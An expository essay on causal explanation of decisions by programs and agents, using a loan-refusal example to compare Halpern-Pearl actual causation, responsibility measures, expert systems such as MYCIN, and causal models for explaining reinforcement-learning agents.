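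*Causal storyboards help illuminate causal complexity* (van Gelder, 2015) describes Klein's answer, a "causal landscape". Klein calls it a hybrid because it keeps the whole diagram of causes and their connections while identifying the few most important ones. He chooses these by how much impact each factor had and how easily someone could have negated it, or could negate it in future.

Suppose the lender's program wrongly refuses 300 people in one week. The lender gets its debt figures from a credit bureau, which on Monday starts counting unused credit-card limits as debt. Someone who owes 5,000 and could borrow another 12,000 now appears to owe 17,000, so fails the debt test. The lender's software imports the new figures without checking whether they have jumped. A clerk reviews one refusal in twenty and doesn't notice the pattern until Friday. An advertising campaign has also doubled applications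 that week.

The lender's engineers rerun the week with each factor removed in turn:

| Factor | Wrong refusals without it | How easily the lender could remove it |
|---|---|---|
| The bureau counts unused credit as debt | 0 | Hard, because the bureau sets its own definitions |
| The software does not check for sudden jumps | 10 | Easy, with a day's programming |
| The clerk reviews only one refusal in twenty | 120 | Fairly hard, because it needs more staff |
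| Advertising has doubled applications | 150 | Easy, but the lender wants the customers |
| The program has a debt limit | 0 | Hard, because the limit prevents bad loans |

Most people would probably say that the bureau caused the wrong refusals, since its definition had changed. This is true, but a lender that stopped there would still be exposed to the bureau's next change. The landscape would highlight the missing check, which had almost as much impact and is far easier to fix. A linear chain could miss the check altogether, because "The bureau changed its definition, so debts looked larger, so people failed the debt test" seems complete without mentioning a safeguard that did not exist. A list could include the missing check but would not show that it mattered only because the figures had changed.

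The criteria still leave a good deal to judgement. Taken literally, they also favour cancelling the advertising, which someone has to recognise as a bad fix. It would have been easy and would have halved the wrong refusals, but only by halving the applications. The program would have been just as unreliable for everyone who did apply.

The impacts are also not shares of the blame, because the same refusal counts under every factor that was necessary for it. Removing the five factors one at a time would have prevented 300, 290, 180, 150 and 300 wrong refusals, which adds up to 1,220, about four times the number that occurred.

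The opposite problem arises with the original applicant, who failed both tests. Her income and her debt each have no impact when measured alone, although changing both would have reversed the decision. An investigator who tests only single factors would leave both out of the landscape.

How easily someone can remove a factor also depends on who they are. The lender can't change the bureau's definition, but the bureau can, so a landscape drawn up for a regulator might highlight a different row. Van Gelder notes that people might blame lung cancer on tobacco companies, cigarette smoke or smokers' free choices, depending on who is explaining and why. He concludes that people negotiate causes as much as they discover them, though he allows that the underlying causal history may be objective. That allowance matters because a reader's interests can properly decide which row of the table to highlight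 but can't change the number of wrong refusals in it.

A landscape is best suited to repair and prevention. It is less suited to assigning responsibility, because the person who could most easily have prevented a problem may not be the one whose job it was to prevent it. The original applicant does not need a landscape, since they have one decision to understand and three inputs to consider.

### Turning "why?" into a question with an answer

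Someone who receives a bare "why?" can work through five steps before looking for causes.

1. Ask what the person wants to do with the answer, whether that is to predict the system, repair it, rely on it, contest a decision or hold someone responsible.
2. Ask what they expected instead, and whether they are thinking of a different outcome, another person's case or an earlier one.
3. Agree on what to hold fixed. The lender's limits are background for an applicant who wants a loan, but not for a regulator who suspects that they are unfair.
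4. Write the question out as "Why this rather than that, given these conditions?", and name a change to the system or its inputs that would show whether a proposed answer is right.
5. Choose the simplest form of account that includes every cause the person needs for their purpose.

Suppose the applicant wants to reapply in a few months, is comparing herself with last year, and knows nobody who would act as guarantor. Her question becomes "Why did the program refuse me this year when it approved me last year, given the same limits and no guarantor?" The lender can run the program with last year's income and this year's debt, and then with this year's income and last year's debt. The program refuses her both times, so the answer has to include both her income and her debt. She needs to earn at least 5,000 more and owe at least 5,000 less.

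Sometimes the fourth step fails because no change to the program would bear on the question. If her real question is why a lender should care about her debts at all, she is asking for a justification, and someone at the lender should give it.

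## Working out which factors caused a decision

The applicant failed the lender's income and debt tests and had no guarantor. All three facts seem relevant to her refusal, but their causal roles differ. Computer scientists and philosophers have developed formal definitions of an actual cause, which can be applied to a structural causal model and the facts of one case to identify the factors that brought about the outcome.

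### The but-for test

Under the simplest procedure, which lawyers call the but-for test, a factor caused an outcome if the outcome would not have happened without it. Halpern and Hitchcock (2011), in *Actual Causation and the Art of Modeling*, trace the idea back at least to David Hume in 1748 and say the test is perhaps the most widely used in injury cases. Anyone can run the test on a program by changing one fact at a time.

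| What changes | Income test | Debt test | Guarantor | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Fail | Fail | No | Refuse |
| She has a guarantor | Fail | Fail | Yes | Approve |
| She passes the income test | Pass | Fail | No | Refuse |
| She passes the debt test | Fail | Pass | No | Refuse |
| She passes both tests | Pass | Pass | No | Approve |

She would have got the loan with a guarantor, so the lack of one is a but-for cause of the refusal. Passing either test alone would not have helped, so by this standard neither her low income nor her high debt was a cause. But her low income would have been a but-for cause if her debt had been small, and it is hard to accept that a second fault in her application stops the first from being a cause. The usual example in the literature is a forest fire that starts when lightning strikes and an arsonist drops a match. Either would have been enough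 to start the fire, so by the but-for test neither caused it.

The test also fails when one cause produces the effect before another can, which philosophers call preemption. Suzy and Billy both throw rocks at a bottle, and Suzy's rock arrives first and shatters it. Billy's would have shattered it a moment later, so Suzy's throw is not a but-for cause. Most people would still say that she broke the bottle and Billy didn't.

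### Halpern and Pearl's definition

Joseph Halpern and Judea Pearl kept the but-for test but also applied it under altered circumstances, which they call contingencies. The applicant's low income made no difference to the actual decision, but it would have if she had passed the debt test. They published their definition in 2001 and updated it in 2005, and Halpern changed it again in *A Modification of the Halpern-Pearl Definition of Causality* (2015). In every version only endogenous variables can be causes, so the lending model needs an additional endogenous variable that copies the applicant's answer about a guarantor.

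In the 2001 version, a factor X is an actual cause of an outcome if it meets these conditions:

- AC1. X had the value in question, and the outcome happened.
- AC2(a). There is some other value of X, and some contingency that sets a group of other variables W to chosen values, under which the outcome would not have happened.
- AC2(b). Under the same contingency, the outcome still happens if X keeps its actual value. This must remain true if one also resets any of the variables outside W to the values they actually had.
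- AC3. X contains nothing superfluous. If X is a combination of several factors, no smaller part of it meets the other conditions.

To check whether low income is a cause, we let W be the debt test and set it to "pass". If the income test is also set to "pass", the program approves the loan, which satisfies AC2(a). If the income test stays at "fail", the program refuses the loan, which satisfies AC2(b). AC1 holds because she failed the income test and the program refused her, and AC3 holds because low income is a single factor, so nothing can be removed from it. Low income is therefore a cause, and swapping the two tests shows that high debt is too. The missing guarantor is a but-for cause, so it needs no contingency, and Halpern proves that a but-for cause is a cause in all three versions of the definition.

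AC2(b) rules out Billy's throw as a cause when the model has separate variables for whether each rock hits the bottle. In the contingency where Suzy doesn't throw, the bottle shatters only if Billy throws, so his throw satisfies AC2(a). But his rock never actually hit the bottle. If the variable for whether his rock hits is reset to its actual value, the bottle stays whole even though he throws, so his throw fails AC2(b).

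The 2005 update answered a counterexample by Mark Hopkins and Pearl. A prisoner will die if A loads B's gun and B fires it, or if C loads and fires his own gun. In the example, A loads B's gun, B does not fire, and C shoots the prisoner. Under the 2001 version, A's loading the gun is a cause of the death, because it would have mattered if B had fired and C hadn't. The update requires AC2(b) to hold even when only some of the variables in W take their altered values. If C doesn't fire and B does what he actually did, the prisoner lives, so A's loading the gun is no longer a cause. Low income still counts as a cause under this stricter condition, since an applicant who fails the income test and has no guarantor is refused whatever her debt.

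Halpern's 2015 version is simpler. A contingency may freeze variables only at their actual values, so AC2(b) holds automatically and he drops it. Low income is no longer a cause by itself, because the debt test can be frozen only at "fail", and passing the income test then doesn't change the decision. Changing both results reverses the decision, but changing either alone does not, so failing both tests is one joint cause. Halpern calls each failure "part of a cause". The missing guarantor is still a cause by itself.

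The modified version seems more useful to the applicant. Its two causes match the two ways she could get the loan, by finding a guarantor or by fixing both her income and her debt. The earlier versions identify three separate causes, and she could easily conclude that fixing any one of them would be enough.

*Sufficient, Necessary and Complete Causal Explanations in Image Classification* (2025) gives up this advantage by adopting Halpern's convention that part of a cause is a cause, so the versions again agree about the applicant. Richard Wright's NESS test, a legal test that Halpern compares with the structural definition in *Cause, Responsibility, and Blame* (2014), leads to the same three causes. Under this test, a cause is a necessary element of a set of conditions sufficient for the outcome. Low income and no guarantor were together sufficient for the refusal, but having no guarantor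 would not have been sufficient without the low income, so the low income counts as a cause.

### Where the definitions disagree

The versions also differ on other cases. In the antidote case below, nobody has poisoned the coffee, so the person who drinks it would have survived without the antidote. In the river case, 80 kilograms of pollutant are enough to kill the fish, and one company dumps 100 kilograms while another dumps 60.

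| Possible cause | 2001 version | 2005 version | 2015 version |
|---|---|---|---|
| The applicant's low income | Cause | Cause | Part of a cause |
| Loading the gun that B never fires | Cause | Not a cause | Not a cause |
| A bodyguard's needless antidote | Cause | Cause | Part of a cause |
| The 60 kilograms of pollutant | Depends on what the other company could have dumped | Depends on what the other company could have dumped | Not a cause |

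The river case is awkward for all of these definitions. The law would usually treat the smaller polluter as a contributor, and it seems wrong for that to depend on whether the larger polluter could have dumped, say, 50 kilograms instead. Halpern would leave such cases to separate measures of responsibility and blame. He knows of no convincing way to prove that any definition is the right one, and argues only that his is useful.

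That may be enough for someone explaining a program, because the disagreement is over which factors to call causes, not what the program would do. She would give the applicant the same advice about how to get the loan whichever definition she preferred.

### How the choice of variables changes the answer

The choice of variables causes more trouble. Suppose the program tests income first and looks at debt only if the applicant passes. An engineer might then add two variables, "rejected at the income step" and "rejected at the debt step". The applicant's case now has the same structure as the example of the two rocks. If we hold "rejected at the debt step" at its actual value of "no" and let her pass the income test, the program approves her. Low income is now a cause by itself, and high debt is no longer part of any cause. Yet this program makes the same decision on every application as one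 that runs both tests together.

This affects McDonnell's example, in which a short employment contract conceals ethnic discrimination. If the system checks the contract first and the model includes that order, all three versions count the contract as a cause but not the ethnicity. The causes also no longer match what the applicant could change to get the loan, because the modeller can hold a variable fixed, which the applicant can't do.

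McDonnell's use of contrasts helps here. Suzy's throw explains why the glass broke at that moment rather than slightly later, but not why it broke rather than staying whole. Similarly, the applicant's low income explains why the program rejected her at the first step rather than the second, but does not by itself explain why it rejected her rather than approving her.

An explanation can also mislead by citing a value that is too specific. McDonnell borrows an example from the philosopher Stephen Yablo about a pigeon that pecks at anything red. Saying that it pecked at a scarlet patch "because the patch was scarlet" wrongly suggests that it would have ignored a crimson one. Likewise, telling the applicant "because your income is 35,000" could suggest that 36,000 would have passed. Saying "because your income is below 40,000" would prevent that misunderstanding.

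Halpern and Hitchcock accept that the choice of variables is partly subjective, and that judgements about actual causes are therefore partly subjective too. They deny that this makes causation itself subjective. Once a modeller has chosen the variables, the world determines the equations between them, and other people can in principle check those equations by intervening. Halpern sees it as a strength that judgements about causes depend on the chosen variables, since someone who adds variables for how an outcome came about presumably cares how it came about.

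Even with these replies, a modeller can still choose variables that suit her. *Designing Accountable Systems* (2021) therefore recommends a clear rationale for every causal model and, ideally, peer review. *Appropriate Causal Models and the Stability of Causation* (2014) describes building a good model as more of an art than a science. Modelling software takes less judgement than modelling most subjects, because an engineer can read the code to see whether the program stops at the first failed test. She must then decide whether the order of the tests matters to the person asking. It matters to a colleague who wonders why the program never recorded a debt result, but not to an applicant who wants the loan.

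### Degrees of responsibility

These definitions make causation all or nothing. Under the 2001 version, every vote for a candidate who wins 11 to 0 is a cause of his victory, just as it would be if he had won 6 to 5. In *Responsibility and Blame*, Chockler and Halpern add a measure that distinguishes these cases. A factor's degree of responsibility is 1/(k + 1), where k is the smallest number of other changes that would make the outcome depend on that factor. At 6 to 5, each winning vote is decisive, so k is 0 and the degree is 1. At 11 to 0, five other people would have to change their votes first, so k is 5 and the degree is 1/6.

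The missing guarantor made the difference without any other change, so its degree of responsibility is 1/(0 + 1), or 1. Low income would have made a difference after one other change, passing the debt test, so its degree is 1/(1 + 1), or one half. High debt also gets one half. *Causal Explanations for Image Classifiers* (2024) gives the formula for the modified definition, which is 1 divided by the sum of the number of variables in the cause and the number frozen. The joint cause has two variables and needs none frozen, so its degree is 1/(2 + 0), or one half.

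These figures measure how close a factor came to being decisive. Like the impacts in Klein's causal landscape, they are not shares, and the three add up to 2. They also don't reflect how badly the applicant failed a test, so incomes of 39,000 and 5,000 would both get one half.

Tobias Gerstenberg and David Lagnado compared Chockler and Halpern's measure with people's judgements in an experiment that Miller describes. Participants played a game in teams. Each player counted the triangles in an image, and the team won or lost depending on the accuracy of the counts. Participants then rated each player's responsibility for the result. The measure predicted these ratings better than either a simple but-for model or a model in which responsibility depends on the size of a player's error. If two players each miscount badly enough to lose the round on their own, the but-for model gives neither of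 them any responsibility, while Chockler and Halpern's measure gives each a responsibility of one half.

*Causality and Responsibility for Formal Verification and Beyond* (2016) claims only that the measure captures how people allocate responsibility "at a qualitative level". The experiment was also about teammates, whom people are used to praising and blaming, so it is weaker evidence of how people would rank a program's inputs.

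Responsibility depends on what happened, whereas blame also depends on what someone knew. Chockler and Halpern define the degree of blame as the degree of responsibility a person should expect an action to have, given the possibilities they consider before acting. Suppose an adviser tells a customer not to bother with a guarantor because he thinks she has an 80 per cent chance of passing both tests. The degree of responsibility is 0 if she passes, because there is no refusal, and 1 if she fails either test. His degree of blame is 0.8 × 0 + 0.2 × 1, or 0.2. But if he should have looked at her figures, which would have shown that she would fail, his degree of blame relative to what he should have known is 1. Chockler and Halpern note that a court may care more about the second figure.

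### The cost of exact answers

The lending program has three yes-or-no factors, which give eight combinations, few enough to check by hand. Each further factor doubles the number, so thirty factors give more than a billion. Halpern proves that deciding whether a single factor is a cause under his modified definition is NP-complete, which means that no known method solves the problem quickly in every case. The problem is harder under earlier versions of the definition, and computing degrees of responsibility is also intractable in general.

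These results describe the worst case, and many practical questions are much easier. The but-for test on one factor takes a single run of the program. For large systems, researchers use approximations. *Causal Explanations for Image Classifiers*, for example, ranks the regions of an image by approximate responsibility, and the number of classifier runs grows only in proportion to the number of pixels. However, the result may not be the true minimal set of causes.

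### What the questioner already knows

Even a correct list of causes may not explain anything to someone who already knows them. Halpern and Pearl, in *Causes and Explanations*, therefore define an explanation relative to the questioner's knowledge, which they represent as the set of situations that she considers possible. For someone who knows the causal model, a fact explains an outcome if it meets four conditions:

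- EX1. The outcome happens in every situation she considers possible, because she takes it as established.
- EX2. In each of those situations where the fact is true, it is sufficient as a cause of the outcome, meaning that it includes an actual cause.
- EX3. No smaller part of the fact would do.
- EX4. She considers it possible that the fact is true and possible that it is false, so learning it would tell her something.

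The explanation of why the applicant was refused depends on what the questioner knows. The answers below use the earlier definition of a cause, as Halpern and Pearl did.

| What the questioner knows, besides the refusal | What would explain it |
|---|---|
| The rule, but nothing about the applicant | "Her income was too low" or "Her debt was too high" |
| The rule and her income | "Her debt was too high" |
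| The rule and all her details | Nothing further |
| All her details, but not the rule | The part of the rule that she failed |

The applicant's debt still counts as an explanation for a loan officer who knows the rule and has seen the applicant's income, because she cannot work out the debt from the refusal.

More surprisingly, the missing guarantor cannot explain a refusal to anyone who knows the rule, even though it has the highest degree of responsibility. The program approves everyone who has a guarantor, so a person who knows the rule can tell from the refusal that the applicant had none, and the explanation fails EX4.

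The four conditions don't fully cover the last row, because this questioner is uncertain about the causal model itself. Halpern and Pearl allow for this by letting an explanation include part of the model. They borrow an example from the philosopher Peter Gärdenfors about a Mr Johansson, who has lung cancer after years of work in asbestos manufacturing. The explanation should supply whichever fact the questioner lacks, either his job or the link between asbestos and cancer. An applicant usually knows her own finances but needs to hear the rule. An engineer usually knows the rule already and needs the facts of the applicant's case.

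*Explaining Image Classifiers* (Chockler and Halpern, 2024) uses a later definition of Halpern's. It no longer requires the explanation to be new to the listener, but the facts cited must guarantee the outcome in every situation under consideration. For a broker considering all possible applications, low income is not enough to explain a refusal, because some people with low incomes have guarantors. "She failed the income test and had no guarantor" is enough, because nobody in that position gets the loan.

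Explanations can also be partial. Victoria has a tan, and someone suggests this is because she went to the Canary Islands. This might be wrong, because the islands could have been cloudy and she could have used a tanning salon. If the questioner thinks it 90 per cent likely that the islands were sunny, Halpern and Pearl call the holiday a partial explanation with a goodness of 0.9.

Probabilities can also help when people are unsure of the causal model. Halpern and Hitchcock suggest assigning a probability to each possible model and using these to work out how likely it is that a given factor was a cause. Suppose an engineer thinks there is a 70 per cent chance that the program stops at the first failed test, in which case high debt played no part in the refusal. She should then put the chance that high debt was part of a cause at 30 per cent.

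This only helps if one of the models under consideration is right. Often nobody has a reliable model, so researchers have to infer one from data. Cox (2021) notes in *Information Structures for Causally Explainable Decisions* that the methods of the time could not fully automate this inference with high reliability. The lender has an easier task when explaining its own program, because the code contains the equations, but the code doesn't show why the applicant's income fell or whether large debts make people default.

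### Why people single out the unusual factor

When several factors cause something, people often call one of them "the" cause, and they tend to choose an abnormal one. Halpern and Hitchcock describe someone who leaves work at 5.30 as usual but gets home at 6.10 instead of 6.00 because of unusually bad traffic. Leaving at 5.20 might also have got him home on time, but people would blame the traffic. Normality includes what people ought to do as well as what they usually do. In several experiments, participants' moral beliefs affected their judgements about causes.

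The case of a bodyguard who puts an antidote in unpoisoned coffee shows why a formal theory of causation might need to account for normality. Halpern (2008), in *Defaults and Normality in Causal Structures*, argued that equations alone cannot capture causal judgement, and added a ranking of situations by how normal they are. A contingency then counts only if it is at least as normal as what actually happened. The antidote would have made a difference only if someone had poisoned the coffee, which is abnormal, so the bodyguard did not cause the drinker's survival.

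*Graded Causation and Defaults* (Halpern and Hitchcock, 2013) uses such rankings to compare causes. A factor is a better cause if the situation that shows its influence is more normal, and people tend to call the best one "the" cause. Suppose a homeowner's flowers die in hot, dry weather while she is away, and her neighbour has not watered them. Some philosophers count the neighbour's failure as a cause, and others count only the weather. On this account, they can agree about what would have saved the flowers but disagree about what was normal.

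Normality and responsibility can rank the causes of the applicant's refusal in opposite orders. Suppose most of the lender's customers pass both tests and have no guarantor. Her low income and high debt are then abnormal, and the program would have approved her if she had been like most customers. A guarantor would also have got her the loan, but few customers have one. Most people would therefore probably say that the program refused her because of her finances, although the missing guarantor has twice the degree of responsibility.

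Halpern and Hitchcock admit that adding normality makes a model harder to justify, because the word can refer to statistics, social conventions or moral duties. A lender could pick whichever sense suited it. It is safer to use normality to decide which cause to mention first than to decide which causes to leave out. If the lender mentioned only the applicant's income and debt because guarantors are rare, she might never learn that finding a guarantor would have been enough.

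## Building a system that keeps its own reasons

If the lender's program recorded each test as it ran, an engineer could read the log to see whether it ever checked the applicant's debt. Since the 1970s, researchers have been building systems whose explanations come from a record or model that the system itself uses. This approach suits programs made of rules, but it is harder to apply to agents that learn from experience, because they have no written rules to record.

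### MYCIN's chain of rules

MYCIN, a medical program developed at Stanford, helped doctors identify the bacteria causing an infection and choose drugs to treat it. Its knowledge consisted mostly of if-then rules from medical experts. One rule is that an organism is probably *Neisseria* if it is round and tests negative on a Gram stain, a dye test for bacteria. The rule includes a number, 0.8, for how strongly to believe the conclusion if the conditions definitely hold.

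The program worked backwards from its goals. To identify an organism, it tried rules that drew conclusions about identity. If a rule depended on the organism's category, finding the category became a new goal with rules of its own. When the program needed a fact about the patient, it asked the doctor.

*Methods for Generating Explanations* (Scott, Clancey and colleagues, 1977) describes how MYCIN built a "history tree" as it worked. Each node held a goal and a record of how the program had pursued it, including which rules succeeded and why others failed. A doctor could type WHY to move up the tree or HOW to move down it.

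In one example, MYCIN asks whether the patient caught the infection in hospital, and the doctor types WHY. The program replies that it is trying to determine the organism's category, and prints the rule it is using. The organism is already known to be Gram-negative, rod-shaped and able to live with or without oxygen. Under this rule, if the patient did not catch it in hospital, it probably belongs to the Enterobacteriaceae, a large family of bacteria. A second WHY brings up the higher-level goal, which is to use the category to help identify the organism. If the doctor types HOW about the oxygen finding, MYCIN cites the rule that produced it. For the Gram stain, it answers "You said so" and gives the number of the question the doctor answered.

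These answers could expose mistakes. *Extensions to Rules for Explanation and Tutoring* (Clancey, 1983) describes a consultation in which MYCIN concluded that a patient was not taking steroids without asking about them. It had asked whether the patient's defences against infection were weakened, and the user had said no. MYCIN then used one rule to conclude that the patient's immune system was not suppressed, and another to conclude that the patient had not received steroids. A doctor who had answered too quickly could trace the wrong conclusion back to that answer.

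MYCIN's explanations were faithful largely because it translated the same rules it ran into English. Each of about 60 basic functions had an English template, so a rule's description changed whenever the rule did. The exception was the procedure for selecting and trying rules. Programmers had written their own understanding of it into the explanation routines, which could go on describing the old procedure after somebody changed it.

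### The reasons behind the rules

Repeating the rule a program used shows that the program applied it, but not why anyone should accept it. One of MYCIN's rules was not to prescribe the antibiotic tetracycline to children under eight. As Clancey explains, the drug settles in developing bones and can blacken a child's permanent teeth. The rule didn't include this reason because MYCIN could choose the right drug without it. In Miller's terms, the program could explain its decision but not justify it.

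Clancey noticed how much the rules left out when he tried to use them to teach medical students. MYCIN could not explain its strategy either. A rule about steroids checks first that the patient has meningitis and then that the meningitis is bacterial. A doctor would recognise a plan of moving from the general to the specific, but the plan existed only in the order of the conditions. In other cases the order reflected no plan, because MYCIN tried the rules for a goal in numerical order, and the numbers depended on when people had entered the rules. The true reason MYCIN asked about alcoholism before steroids could be that someone had entered the alcoholism rule first.

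*NEOMYCIN* (Clancey and Letsinger, 1981) described a successor that kept the diagnostic strategy separate from the medical facts. The strategy consisted of "metarules" for deciding what to do next. *Strategic Explanations for a Diagnostic Consultation System* (Hasling, Clancey and Rennels, 1983) counted 74 metarules for 30 tasks, such as testing a hypothesis, and none of them mentioned medicine. When NEOMYCIN asks whether a patient called Mary has a fever, a doctor who types WHY learns that the program is testing whether she has an infection, and that fever is strongly associated with infection. The program can also state the general principle without mentioning Mary. Because the metarules direct the consultation, the explanation gives the strategy that led to the question.

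This holds only if the metarules control everything. Hasling and colleagues found that actions hidden in ordinary program code left gaps in the explanations, so they rewrote two pieces of that code as tasks and metarules. They had not yet given the program justifications for the metarules themselves.

In *Explaining and Justifying Expert Consulting Programs*, Swartout (1981) tried to supply the medical reasons behind the advice of a program that helped doctors choose doses of digitalis, a heart drug that is poisonous in excess. The program could translate its code into English, but the translation included bookkeeping steps, such as adding a condition to the list of reasons for a reduction, and left out why high calcium called for a lower dose. Swartout compares the program to a cook who can follow a cake recipe without knowing what the baking powder is for.

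His solution was XPLAIN, a system that wrote the dosing program and recorded how it did so. It started with a model of medical causes and a set of general principles. One principle was to reduce the dose if a finding in the patient can cause a dangerous condition that the drug can also cause. In the medical model, low potassium and too much digitalis both make other parts of the heart more likely to take over its pace, which can lead to a dangerous rhythm. XPLAIN matched these facts to the principle and wrote code to lower the dose when potassium is low. A doctor who asked why the program needed the potassium level would get this causal argument. If she then asked about calcium, XPLAIN would point out the similarity and give a shorter answer.

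The finished program did not consult the medical model when it calculated a dose. The facts about potassium had their effect earlier, when XPLAIN wrote that step into the code. They are still causally connected to the step, which an explanation written afterwards by a programmer might not be. But someone has to build the medical model first, and XPLAIN had rewritten only the major portions of the old program.

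### A causal model for a learning agent

In reinforcement learning, an agent tries actions, receives numerical rewards and gradually adjusts its policy, which determines what it does in each situation. The policy is often a neural network, so it contains no rules that a person could read. A log of the agent's actions would not include the alternatives either. *Causal-based approaches to explain and learn from self-extension* (2026), a review of work on robots, also treats actions that a robot could have taken but did not as things to explain. Explaining them requires a model of what those actions would have done.

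In *Explainable Reinforcement Learning Through a Causal Lens* (2019), Madumal, Miller and colleagues built such a model for an agent playing a simplified version of StarCraft II, a strategy game in which players construct buildings, raise armies and attack each other. The agent could choose from four actions, and nine variables described the state of the game.

A person first draws a graph of which variables influence which others, and labels each arrow with the action through which the influence happens. For example, an arrow labelled "build supply depot" runs from the number of workers to the number of supply depots. Other arrows run from depots and barracks to the size of the army, and from the army to the agent's goals, which are the numbers of enemy units and buildings destroyed.

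The graph gives only the direction of each influence, so the system learns an equation for each one from the agent's experience during training. After each action, it stores the action, the reward, and the states before and after. It then fits the equations to these records, updating only those for the action taken. For instance, when the agent builds a depot, the system adjusts the equation that predicts the number of depots from the number of workers.

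The system answers "Why did you build a supply depot?" by following the arrows from the action to the goals. Its answer is that the agent built the depot to have more depots, because more depots allow a larger army, and a larger army destroys more enemy units and buildings. If the chain is long, the system keeps the first and last links and drops the rest.

A "why not" question requires a comparison. Suppose the agent built a depot and a user asks why it did not build barracks.

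| Variable | Actual state | State in which the model favours barracks |
|---|---|---|
| Workers | 12 | 12 |
| Supply depots | 1 | 3 |
| Barracks | 2 | 2 |
| Army units | 22 | 22 |

The system uses its equations to estimate the state in the last column, then keeps only what differs, as Lipton's account of contrastive explanation recommends. Here that is the number of depots. The system's answer is that building a depot was more desirable because it would give the agent more depots, with the goal of destroying more units and buildings. The printed sentence leaves out the depot counts, one and three, from which the user could have learned when to expect barracks.

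Madumal and colleagues tested the explanations on 120 people in four equal groups. Participants watched clips of the game, and those in three of the groups could ask "why" and "why not" questions. The fourth group received no explanations. All participants then predicted the agent's next action in eight new clips, scoring two points for a correct prediction and one for "I don't know".

| Explanation | Average score out of 16 |
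|---|---|
| Causal model | 10.90 |
| Causal model with more detailed actions | 10.20 |
| Variables that the action was likely to increase | 8.97 |
| None | 8.53 |

The basic causal model did significantly better than no explanation (p = 0.006) and than the list of variables (p = 0.034), but the detailed version did not. The averages hardly changed when the researchers gave no points for "I don't know". On that scoring, participants averaged about five and a half correct predictions out of eight with the causal model and just over four without explanations, which is a useful improvement but not a large one. Participants also found the causal explanations more satisfying than the list of variables, though not significantly easier to understand, and their trust in the agent did not differ significantly.

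The model predicts what actions do in the game, whereas the agent's own policy chooses the actions. In StarCraft II, the model predicted the agent's next action up to 94.7 per cent of the time, but for a simulated two-legged walker with continuous movements the figure was only 56.9 per cent. Even when the prediction is correct, the explanation may not give the agent's actual reason. If the agent built depots because of some quirk of its training, the explanation would still be that it built them to destroy more enemies. Running the agent with three depots would show whether it then builds barracks, but the method relies on the model's estimate instead.

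### Recent models of agents

Later researchers have tried to avoid drawing the graph by hand. *CausalXRL* (Zhang, Papenhausen and Mueller, 2026) learns it from recordings of the agent's play, though experts still choose the variables, such as the number of barracks each side has. For every pair of variables, the system fits a statistical model of how one affects changes in the other, controlling for the others. It draws an arrow only if nearly all the estimated effects point in the same direction.

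The resulting models predicted the agent's actions with 86.0 per cent accuracy in the most complex of four test environments, a simple strategy game, compared with 80.3 per cent for a decision tree. In the simplest environment, the decision tree did better, with 94.1 per cent against the causal models' 91.4 per cent. Eight experienced players also answered questions about what would happen next in a game. They got all eight right with the causal models and four of eight without them. Zhang and colleagues treat this result as suggestive because there were so few answers. They also describe their graphs as surrogates for the agent's behaviour and do not claim to recover its internal reasoning. The arrows in the graphs could mislead if the experts leave out a variable that affects two others.

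Intervening directly reduces that risk. In *Learning Nonlinear Causal Reductions to Explain Reinforcement Learning Policies*, Kekić, Schneider and colleagues (2025) randomly disturb an agent's actions while it runs and record the effect on its total reward. They use this data to learn a simpler causal model that responds to such disturbances roughly as the original system does. In tests that included a robot playing table tennis, the method revealed biases in the policies and ways they failed. It explains why a policy succeeds or fails overall, so it is more useful to an engineer than to someone asking why the robot made a particular stroke.

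A user who cannot retrain an agent may still be able to change its surroundings. *Explainable Reinforcement Learning Agents Using World Models* (Singh, Alabdulkarim and colleagues, 2025) presents a way to show such a user what the world would have had to look like for the agent to do what she wanted. The agent learns a world model, which predicts the next state from the current state and an action. A second model, trained on the same experience in reverse, predicts the earlier state from the later one. When the user names the action she expected, this reverse model generates a picture of a situation that would have led to it.

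In their study, 70 people watched an agent fail to make coffee in a fictional kitchen because someone had moved, blocked or removed an object. Participants had to choose the right cause from 16 combinations. Those who saw the generated pictures were right 65 per cent of the time, compared with 27 per cent for those who saw only the video and snapshots.

The task may have made the method look better than it is. Singh and colleagues deliberately trained each agent in a single unchanging kitchen, so the pictures probably resembled the original layout, which would have let participants find the cause by spotting the difference. The study doesn't show whether the pictures would help people predict what a more adaptable agent would do. The method also doesn't feed the pictures back to the agent to check whether it takes the expected action.

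A language model can also explain an agent's decisions from a record of its behaviour. *Model-Agnostic Policy Explanations with Large Language Models* (2025) describes a system that fits a decision tree to that record, then gives a language model the path through the tree for one decision. This reduced how much the language model made up. But the path shows how the tree reaches an action, and the agent may have reached the same action in another way.

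### Making an agent use its own report

All these models sit beside the policy. In 2022, three researchers at DeepMind tried to make an agent's description of itself part of the process that chooses its actions. Roy, Kim and Rabinowitz, in *Explainability Via Causal Self-Talk*, begin with five requirements for an explanatory model:

- It should be grounded, using terms whose meaning people know.
- It should be flexible enough to take different forms, such as labels or sentences.
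- It should interfere as little as possible with the system's training and performance.
- It should scale to networks of any size without much extra human work.
- It should be faithful, ideally as a causal model that people can check by intervening.

A common approach is to train a decoder, an extra component that translates the agent's internal state into words or labels. Decoders can meet the first four requirements, but they show only that the agent has some information, not that it uses that information. Roy and colleagues therefore distinguish two kinds of faithfulness. An agent's report is correlationally faithful if the agent behaves in line with it, and causally faithful if changing the report changes the behaviour to match.

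An ordinary decoder cannot be causally faithful, because its output has no effect on the agent. Feeding the output back to the agent as an input does not guarantee an effect, because the agent can ignore it and use its memory, which already contains the same information.

Causal self-talk gets around this by sometimes erasing the memory during training. Normally, the agent's next memory depends on its current memory, a new observation and its latest report. In the experiments, the training procedure replaces the current memory with the one from the start of the episode but leaves the report unchanged. The agent must then use the report to recover what it had learned.

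The training has three versions. The first rewards the agent for doing well after it loses its memory. The second trains it to act as it would have with its memory intact, and the third trains it to reconstruct the lost memory.

The researchers tested the agent in a simulated building with a duck in each of four outer rooms. Each duck had a different made-up name, such as "dax" or "gavagai", and the agent earned a reward for touching the one named in its instructions. The names usually stayed with the same ducks between rounds but had a one in ten chance of being shuffled, so the agent had to remember where each duck was and notice changes. Its report assigned each name to a room, and the researchers trained these reports on the ducks' true locations.

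*Explainability Via Causal Self-Talk* measured causal faithfulness by inserting a report that placed the wanted duck in a random room, then checking whether the agent went there. Feeding an ordinary decoder's output back to the agent barely improved on chance, while all three versions of causal self-talk did much better. The results were weaker when the reports were sentences. The version based on reward still worked best, but memory reconstruction either disrupted the agent's learning or failed to make its reports causally faithful. People could also guide an agent by using the reports to tell it where the ducks were.

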